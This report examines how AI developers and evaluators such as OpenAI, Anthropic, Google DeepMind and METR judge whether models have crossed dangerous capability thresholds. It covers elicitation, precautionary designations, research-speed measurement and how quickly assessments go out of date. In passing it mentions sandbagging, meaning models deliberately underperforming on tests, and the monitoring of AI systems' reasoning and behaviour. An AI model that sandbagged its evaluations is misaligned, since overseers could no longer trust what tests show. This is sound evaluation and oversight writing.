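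OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Its testers try to approximate what an attacker could extract, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also consider what fine-tuning could add. The company combines tests that it can repeat often with rarer, more rigorous studies, and it can reopen an assessment when new evidence appears.

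Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early-warning tests with enough margin that a model would not reach a critical level before the next round. The 2025 revisions replaced the fixed intervals with a general commitment to regular testing. Google DeepMind also pledged to give models suitable scaffolds during testing, so that the tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with those models.

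The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk of sandbagging, and to at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code gives no figure for the margin.

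| Document | Ability that counts | Whose effort | Safety margin | What triggers a new test or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Reachable for less than 1% of training cost | Anthropic's, with the best methods it knows | Sixfold in effective compute | Fourfold effective compute, or three months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Reachable with widely accessible methods | A realistic attacker's | Room for later improvements, no figure | Fourfold effective compute, or six months |
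| Anthropic, February and July 2026 | Varies by threshold, mostly what users could do with the model | Varies, with no general budget | No figure | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reachable by the attackers it considers | The high end of what it expects from them | No figure, but test results count as a lower bound | A new frontier model, or a major change in access |
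| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Reachable before the next round of tests | Google DeepMind's testers' | Enough to last until the next round | Sixfold effective compute, or three months |
| EU code, July 2025 | Reachable by relevant misusers | State of the art, and at least the misusers' | Required, no figure | Usually six months for the most capable models, or sooner if the case for safety weakens |

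None of these documents requires a public demonstration for a model to reach a level. Most count reachable capability, but a "realistic attacker" could be one person with a laptop or a criminal group with a year to work. If Anthropic had published its costs, an outsider could have checked whether it had spent up to 1% of a model's training cost on elicitation. It is much harder to check whether a developer has matched an attacker with no stated budget.

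### Treating a level as reached because nobody can rule it out

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It would apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't also need those of the next level. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which it couldn't show that its models were close to the threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either.

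How developers test models helps explain why such periods occur. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes three kinds of assessment. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has judged safe. If the new model is stronger, specialists can check whether it supplies a skill that attackers usually lack, such as practical laboratory technique. If it does, the developer can simulate much of an attack, for example by giving novices a safe stand-in for the real task and measuring how much the model helps them.

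Comparing benchmark scores is quick, but it can only clear a model that does no better than one already judged safe. Trials with novices give stronger evidence but take much longer. A developer may therefore have a model that scores too high to be cleared by benchmarks, but not yet have results from the trials. The Forum notes that developers may apply precautionary safeguards once a model can supply the skills novices lack. It also advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or sandbagging.

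The table lists four cases in which a developer acted on this basis: two from 2025 involving biological and chemical weapons, and two from 2026 involving cybersecurity.

| Date | Model | Level the developer applied | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, because of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risk, as it had for earlier models |
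| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, but chose caution |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached the level, but couldn't rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Controls for a possible Critical level in cybersecurity | Preliminary tests and expert assessments were too strong to rule it out |

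Anthropic called its decision on Claude Opus 4 precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. In all four announcements, the companies said they could not rule out a capability, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had it.

### From "cannot rule out" to a firm designation

OpenAI later reached a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

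OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level. This conclusion rested on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days, which had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in programming as an agent. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been placed at High. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests.

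On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the level. OpenAI made the firm designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and attributed the change to further evidence and evaluations. A news report, *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, lists public and private benchmarks and expert assessments among the evidence. It reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits.

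A perfect score shows that ExploitBench's problems are no longer hard enough to measure Astra's limit. The score isn't enough to establish that Astra reached the Critical level, which concerns many well-defended systems in real use. OpenAI was also still developing Astra in August. If OpenAI trained it further between the two announcements, the September finding doesn't prove that the August version had already reached that level.

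OpenAI described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", so the designation covers an ability that someone using only a chat window might never see. It also applies to the model without its safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The Critical level calls for safeguards during development. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence before making the announcement, the stricter controls could have come 25 days later, while its staff continued to train and test the model.

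### Whether testers have an advantage over users

Critics of pre-release testing argue that a model's failure on a test gives a reasonable upper limit on its abilities only if the testers had some advantage over the people who will use the model later. Testers could get that advantage by using a version that doesn't refuse requests, or by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI gave experts a version without refusal training in its early biology tests. But critics say testers rarely get a substantial advantage, and that a company's own staff may start using a model before the safety tests are finished.

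Users collectively spend far more time with a model than testers do. Twenty testers who each spend 100 hours on a model put in 2,000 hours, while a million users who each spend one minute put in almost 17,000. This comparison exaggerates the users' advantage, because most of them aren't looking for dangerous abilities and many will type similar things. But only one user has to find a way to elicit such an ability and publish it for others to be able to use it.

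Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this work, which was meant to estimate how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled and well-funded attacker. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the High level in both fields.

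The fine-tuned model did worse than o3. It was slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but it didn't substantially advance what people could already do with open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Few outsiders have OpenAI's training software, computing power and experience, so its researchers were a good stand-in for most attackers in 2025. They are a weaker stand-in for later attackers with newer methods. The verdict also depends on the earlier rating of o3, because scoring below o3 would be less reassuring if OpenAI had failed to bring out some of o3's ability.

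In both its 2023 and 2025 policies, Anthropic warned that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the required safeguard tests, because users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### The costs of acting early and of waiting

Let p be the chance that a model has reached a level, H the cost of restricting a model that hasn't, and L the cost of leaving one that has without safeguards. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

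p > H / (H + L)

In the earlier example, the model failed a test with 60% sensitivity, which left a 15% chance that it had the ability. If adding safeguards too late would do 20 times as much harm as adding them unnecessarily, restricting the model is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 5%, so the assessor should restrict it despite the failed test. If late safeguards would do only five times as much harm, the chance has to exceed about 17%, so the assessor should not restrict the model.

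This rule often restricts harmless models. If a developer restricts ten models that each have a 15% chance of being at the level, it should expect eight or nine of them to be below it. Biologists and people who defend computer networks may lose access to help they need, or may have to apply for it. But if the ten chances are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one model is at the level. A developer that waited for proof in every case would probably leave that model without adequate safeguards for some time.

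A company that restricts its models can also lose customers to rivals that restrict less. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Since February 2026, Anthropic has likewise declined to promise that it will follow its recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what its rivals do.

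Precautionary designations make it harder to know when models reached a level. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for the slow trial that would show whether a model has reached it. Readers may also forget that the designation was precautionary and remember only that the model "was High". A developer can reduce this problem by publishing both decisions with their dates, as OpenAI did for Astra.

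The time between such announcements is a better measure of progress when they rest on the same standard of evidence. Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's High designation for GPT-5.3-Codex and its Critical designation for Astra, but the first was precautionary and the second was firm. The interval from one "cannot rule out" announcement to the next was six months. Even that figure partly reflects the quality of OpenAI's tests, since a developer with weaker tests loses the ability to rule out a level sooner.

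## Anthropic's research-speed threshold and METR's review of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research speed is met when AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Because the threshold concerns AI's effect on that pace, Anthropic can't find out whether it has been met by testing a model. On 5 November 2026, METR judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold.

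Better elicitation in July wouldn't have settled the question, because the evidence is a change in how fast people get results, and it builds up only as they get them. The case resembles the version of the Larch example in which the threshold was doubling the output of a team of engineers.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways a model can meet the threshold. One is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to do this.

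The other way to meet the threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the wording, under which Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

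The measured speedup depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose an index of model ability usually rose 15 points a year before AI contributed much, but rose at a rate of 20 points a year during one long stretch. If it now rises 30 points a year, progress is twice the usual rate but only 1.5 times the fastest earlier rate.

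### Three months of changing statements

Most of the positions in the table come from Zinner's account. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, on models up to 15 July | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast, with no finding of a sustained doubling |
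| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | The threshold was plausibly crossed by July, and progress in October was about twice as fast |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
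| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

The October prospectus described late recognition as a possibility. A week later, Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterward.

### The July models

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company seemed less sure of this than before, because its models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Those tests could no longer show how much room was left, so the case relied more on the trend. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* adds that Anthropic's data showed ability growing faster than linearly, though the company judged this fell short of a doubling.

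METR reviewed that part of the report and had access to a private version of it. METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just under a factor of 2. On an index that used to rise 15 points a year, that difference is less than half a point a year. Someone who read only the public sentence couldn't have known whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, and METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

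In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible, though not necessarily probable, that they had crossed the "early warning threshold". That threshold is the doubling of progress, not the replacement of Anthropic's whole research staff. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

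An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is acute, so a developer can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low. A finding in METR's other report fits the low rating. METR understood that even in October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, and the July models were older and presumably weaker.

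METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely (METR, 2026).

### What METR found inside the company

METR describes the larger investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data that outsiders almost never see, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and surveys in which employees estimated how much AI sped up their work. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

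The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the interval as a probability distribution around 1.9 gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. The index is good evidence that progress sped up, but it leaves unclear whether the company has crossed the threshold.

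METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical one because METR also doubts whether the index measures the right thing. Most of the tests have answers that a program or a grader can check, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

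The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Discussing the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez reported METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doubts that they explain why it lasted. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The pace of progress could therefore have doubled that autumn without meeting the threshold, then met it months later at the same speed, once AI had become the main cause.

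Whether the speedup is close to a doubling also depends on the baseline. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18 times the old rate. Progress with AI would then be nearly double the old rate, but only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have managed without AI. In practice, causes rarely separate this neatly, since a new employee who uses AI contributes both to AI's share of the increase and to the rest.

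Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning about AI's share of the speed-up. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal.

### Why a doubled rate takes months to show

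Suppose an index of model ability has risen steadily by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and the rate suddenly doubles to 2.5 points a month. Each month then adds only 1.25 points to the gap between the old trend and the new one.

| Months after the change | Gain at the old rate | Gain at twice the rate | Gain at 1.9 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
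| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 14.25 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 28.5 |

Individual models don't score exactly on the trend. If a typical model scores 3 points above or below it, the score of a model released a month or two after the change looks like an ordinary good result.

A simple calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose the developer finishes a model every two months and the analyst knows the old trend exactly. The uncertainty in the estimated extra gain per month is then

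standard error = 3 / √(t₁² + t₂² + …)

where each t is the number of months between the change and one of the new models. With models at two and four months, the standard error is 3/√20, or about 0.67 points a month. The true extra gain of 1.25 is 1.9 times that, just below the usual standard for a clear result. A third model at six months brings it to 3.1 times the standard error. So the analyst needs between four and six months to be fairly sure that anything has changed.

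This only establishes that progress sped up. Determining whether the pace doubled is much harder, because ratios of 1.9 and 2 differ by just 1.5 points after a year, half the usual scatter of a single model. If the true ratio is close to 2, no realistic number of models would be enough to identify the month the company crossed the threshold.

A one-time jump makes the problem worse. If a new model scores 7.5 points above the old trend and progress then continues at the old rate, the total gain after six months is 15 points, the same as a doubled rate would have produced. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to METR's result. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs often bring a single jump in ability. When Ord allows for one, he finds that progress on the index is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the invented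 example, an analyst who allows for a jump of unknown size needs models at two, four, six and eight months to get the precision that models at two and four months gave without that allowance.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was only the part of METR's case that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version gave a factor of around two, which makes it less likely that one odd model produced the result. But Ord can't check the redacted pages, which may contain the evidence that could answer him most directly.

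Even a perfect index would show the change late, because a model's score reflects research done before and during its training. By the time the model is scored, the faster research is already months old. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that much of the evidence for acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators."

### Models that outsiders couldn't see

People outside Anthropic faced a further delay because they could only test the models it released. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate afterward. That account is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training the models codenamed Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

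These late models strongly affect the estimate because the gap between the two trends is widest at the end of the series. Mowshowitz describes the estimate rising with new data, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the card for a later Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9. Adding models to a series that really has sped up will often raise the estimate, and progress may also have been speeding up further during those weeks, so the rise doesn't mean that the earlier figures were careless.

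If a developer releases its models four months after it finishes training them, an outsider who needs six months of data will recognize the change after ten months. Some expert forecasts were also well below the result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on password-locked models, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Ajeya Cotra's reading

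Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra compared the two conditions in the July policy with METR's public findings. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it stayed that fast.

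This is compatible with the doubts that METR's and Anthropic's researchers had about July, because Cotra was writing on 6 November about October, after three more months of work and at least two more models. Still, she treats a best estimate of "about twice" as enough. Someone who required strong evidence that the factor was at least 2 would have to reject her reading, because the interval starts at 1.5.

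Cotra also argues that doubled progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and only algorithmic progress had sped up. If algorithms used to contribute 60% of the progress and compute 40%, then doubling the total while compute grows as before requires algorithmic progress to rise from 60% to 160% of the old total, or about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

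Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. Making it two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she calls the figure very uncertain.

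Anthropic's employees reported something similar. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these reports were accurate, the earlier figure of about six was already within Cotra's range for a doubling of progress.

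Surveys like this could give an earlier warning than benchmark trends, since employees notice changes in their own work before the next model is finished. But nobody knows how to convert the answers into a rate of progress. An employee may produce 12 times as much code but still have to wait for an experiment to finish before the project can advance, and people may count tasks they would never have bothered to do without AI. METR considers the answers consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret.

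### Sam McCandlish's response

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its scaling policy, responded to METR on the day the reports came out. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much." He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

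McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. That is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one for withholding an overall estimate of the speed-up or its range of error, which would be little help to competitors trying to copy it. Outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted text describes methods and how much gives estimates of this sort.

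He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy, "in the coming weeks". As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic still said it planned to publish its account of overall trends soon.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

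The formal determination appeared in the prospectus amendment of 10 November. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." It also removed a statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. The amendment does not contradict the system card from the day before, which assessed only Mythos 5.2.

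The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act before the lagging evidence arrives. A company that forecasts a doubling by spring can strengthen its safeguards the autumn before. But the date of the determination then depends on when the company changes its forecast. Two companies with the same models and research could meet the threshold months apart because one is more optimistic about its next training run.

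Outsiders can check an observed doubling if the company releases the scores, but they need the forecasts to check an expected doubling. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts of future models' results. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't name specific future models or give a size or date for the acceleration Anthropic expects.

The November determination therefore doesn't show when the pace doubled. The trend on the index steepened around October 2025, and AI probably became the main cause some time later. METR thinks Anthropic plausibly crossed the threshold by July, and Cotra reads the October evidence as showing that the crossing had happened. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of these dates.

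The delay matters because the policy ties specific plans to the threshold. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to watch for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. If the pace had already doubled by July, nearly four months passed before the company declared the threshold applied. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications."

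## How long a threat assessment stays valid

Anthropic's August and November 2026 statements about its research speed could both have been right when the company made them. A threat assessment describes particular conditions, which may have changed by the time someone reads it.

A negative assessment means that testers did not get one version of model M to do X reliably with a given harness, a given budget and the methods they knew on a given date. People often shorten this to "M cannot do X".

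In the notation used earlier, P(c) is the chance that a model completes a task under configuration c. Let C(t) be the set of configurations that a particular group knows how to build and can afford at time t. Then

best success rate at time t = the highest P(c) for any c in C(t)

C(t) grows as people publish new methods and computation gets cheaper, so the best success rate can rise but not fall. A correct finding that a model cannot do a task may therefore become false even though the model's weights haven't changed. Testers have to withdraw a finding that a model can do the task only if something was wrong with the test.

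### Meta's assessment, written out in full

On 18 April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. They concluded that such models "aren’t likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states." In some of the tests, a model is given a short program with a planted flaw and has to supply an input that exposes it, and none of the models did very well.

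The result for one type of memory error is much narrower when stated in full. By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5% on short, randomly generated programs when it received the whole program in one request and had to reply at once in a fixed format, without tools, written reasoning or a way to test its answer. The paper's discussion calls the model GPT-4, but according to a footnote, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 didn't support the required format.

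Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, published much higher scores on the same tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates their post to 20 June. Their scaffold, Naptime, lets a model look through the code, run scripts, use a debugger and have its answer checked automatically, in up to 16 steps per attempt.

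The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average scores on the two types of test that Glazunov and Brand used.

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 5% | 16% |
| Google's rerun of Meta's prompt, one attempt | 2% | 16% |
| The same, with more reliable crash detection | – | 32% |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 20% | 42%, with the better detection |
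| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 36% |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 100% | 76% |
| The same, after removing an unintended shortcut | – | 55% |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold raised the score more than extra attempts did. With one attempt, it raised the score from 2% to 71%. Without it, twenty attempts reached 20%, all of it partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 50% with more attempts.

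On the other tests, better crash detection doubled the score before the model had any tools. Naptime then added only 4 points when the model had one attempt, but 34 when it had twenty. Some of the 76% also came from a fault in the tests that let models pass by an easy route Meta hadn't intended. After the Google researchers fixed this fault, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55% with Naptime and 32% without it.

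The size of the improvement therefore depends on which two rows a reader compares. In their summary, Glazunov and Brand report gains of up to 20 times by comparing Meta's 5% with a 100% that took repeated attempts. They also compare the 76% with an earlier 24%, although their own table gives 16% as Meta's figure for GPT-4 Turbo. The 24% probably belongs to another model in Meta's paper.

Other models' gains varied widely. On the buffer overflow tests, with 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 2% to 99%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 19% to 21%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with Naptime, and up to 72% after the researchers added one sentence telling it what kind of solution to look for. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complicated scaffold. An assessor who had seen only the April scores couldn't have told which of these models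 would gain the most.

### What the first assessment got right

Google's rerun confirmed that Meta's scores were roughly correct for the test conditions. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that skill at exploiting flaws may grow with general coding ability, and the stronger models' larger gains are consistent with that.

Glazunov and Brand's practical conclusion also held up, at least for a while. They wrote that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work. The tests always contain a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of the difficulty in real work is deciding where to look in a large system.

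Treating the scores as evidence about the models in general was a mistake. Bhatt and colleagues had chosen tests that would indicate a "significant breakthrough" if models could solve them reliably. Within two months, GPT-4 Turbo completely solved one type of test, and the people who got it to do so described the result as rather basic. So the low score had understated what the model could do, and the high score would have overstated it if interpreted as Meta had suggested.

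The assessment already underestimated reachable capability on the day it appeared, rather than going out of date two months later. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and Google had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, so a competent team could probably have raised the scores considerably in April.

Google's own June verdict is a better example of an assessment going out of date. On 1 November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before it reached a release. The flaw was in real software, though finding one flaw doesn't amount to a change in daily work. With Meta's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored no more than 2% on the buffer overflow tests, although Google may have updated the model between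 June and November.

### Why some assessments age faster

A rough formula shows how the main causes combine. Let S be the score at which a model reaches a threshold and s the score it got in the test. Suppose better methods add r points a month to what people can get from the same weights, and the testers publish d months after testing. Then

months of validity left at publication = (S − s) / r − d

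Larch scored 20 in February against a threshold of 50. If methods add 3 points a month, the assessment stays valid for ten months after the test. If the developer takes seven months to publish it, only three of those months remain when readers see it. Real improvements come in jumps, as with Naptime on the buffer overflow tests, so the formula is useful for planning but can't predict when the assessment will expire.

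A threat assessment has to stay valid for longer if the model's weights are public. Meta's paper tested GPT-4 Turbo, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and Llama 3, which anyone could download. If someone invents a scaffold that makes both models dangerous, OpenAI can restrict access to its model, but Meta can't recall the copies of Llama 3. So an assessment of GPT-4 Turbo only has to hold until the next test, while one of Llama 3 has to hold for as long as people keep copies. Developers can forecast how much future methods will add to a model's capabilities, as Redwood Research suggests, but for public weights the forecast would have to cover years.

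A developer that hosts its model can also watch how customers use it. If a customer had built the July scaffold for Larch, the developer might have noticed unusually long sessions that ended in finished software, and it could have rerun the 100 jobs that week. Monitoring won't reveal what a thief does with stolen weights, and a careful attacker can avoid notice by spreading the work over many accounts. But monitoring may let the developer learn of a new method from its first user, while a developer of public weights has to wait for someone to publish the method.

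Retesting takes money and staff, so it happens less often than it could. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has limited capacity and may measure a new model only some time after its release, or skip it. Several policies call for a new review every three to six months, which leaves room for 9 to 18 points of unseen improvement at Larch's rate. Meta released the next edition of its security tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), after four months and included a study of how much models help people.

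Only new methods can overturn a claim that a particular set of weights can't do something. A claim that AI in general can't do it can also be overturned by new models, so it goes out of date much faster. Readers easily mistake the first claim for the second.

### A trial that took half a year to appear

The results behind a threat assessment can be months old by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in mid-2025 to test whether language models help novices with biology laboratory work, and published it in February 2026. They found no significant difference in how many novices completed the whole series of tasks between those with models and those with only the internet.

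A randomized trial is among the strongest kinds of evidence about what a model does for its users, because the two groups differ only in their access to the model. It is also slow, since participants have to do weeks of laboratory work and researchers then have to analyze and write up the results.

About seven months passed between the trial and its publication. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models, measured at a 50% success rate rather than the 80% AISI used, had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it triples in seven months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and nobody knows whether models' help with laboratory work improves at a similar pace. Still, someone who read the trial in February 2026 as a finding about the models then on sale was assuming that this help hadn't improved much since the trial.

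After those seven months, the finding is still good evidence about novices who used mid-2025 models in the ways they knew at the time. But it dates from the summer of the trial, so readers who know only the publication date will think it is half a year newer than it is.

### Results that hindsight lowers

Estimates of what models could do have mostly risen in hindsight so far, but they can also fall when testers find a mistake in their analysis or decide that some successes shouldn't count.

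In March 2026, METR corrected its time horizons without retesting any models, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Timothy Lee's article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that probably date from before and after this correction. METR's Joel Becker remembered an estimate of about 14.5 hours in an interview, while METR's page listed 12 hours at the start of April.

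A change of that size is small compared with the uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit.

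The intervals were already wide in January, when METR's notes on the limits of its method (METR, 2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If a policy had set a threshold at eight hours, the estimate would have put the model below it, but the model could plausibly have been above it.

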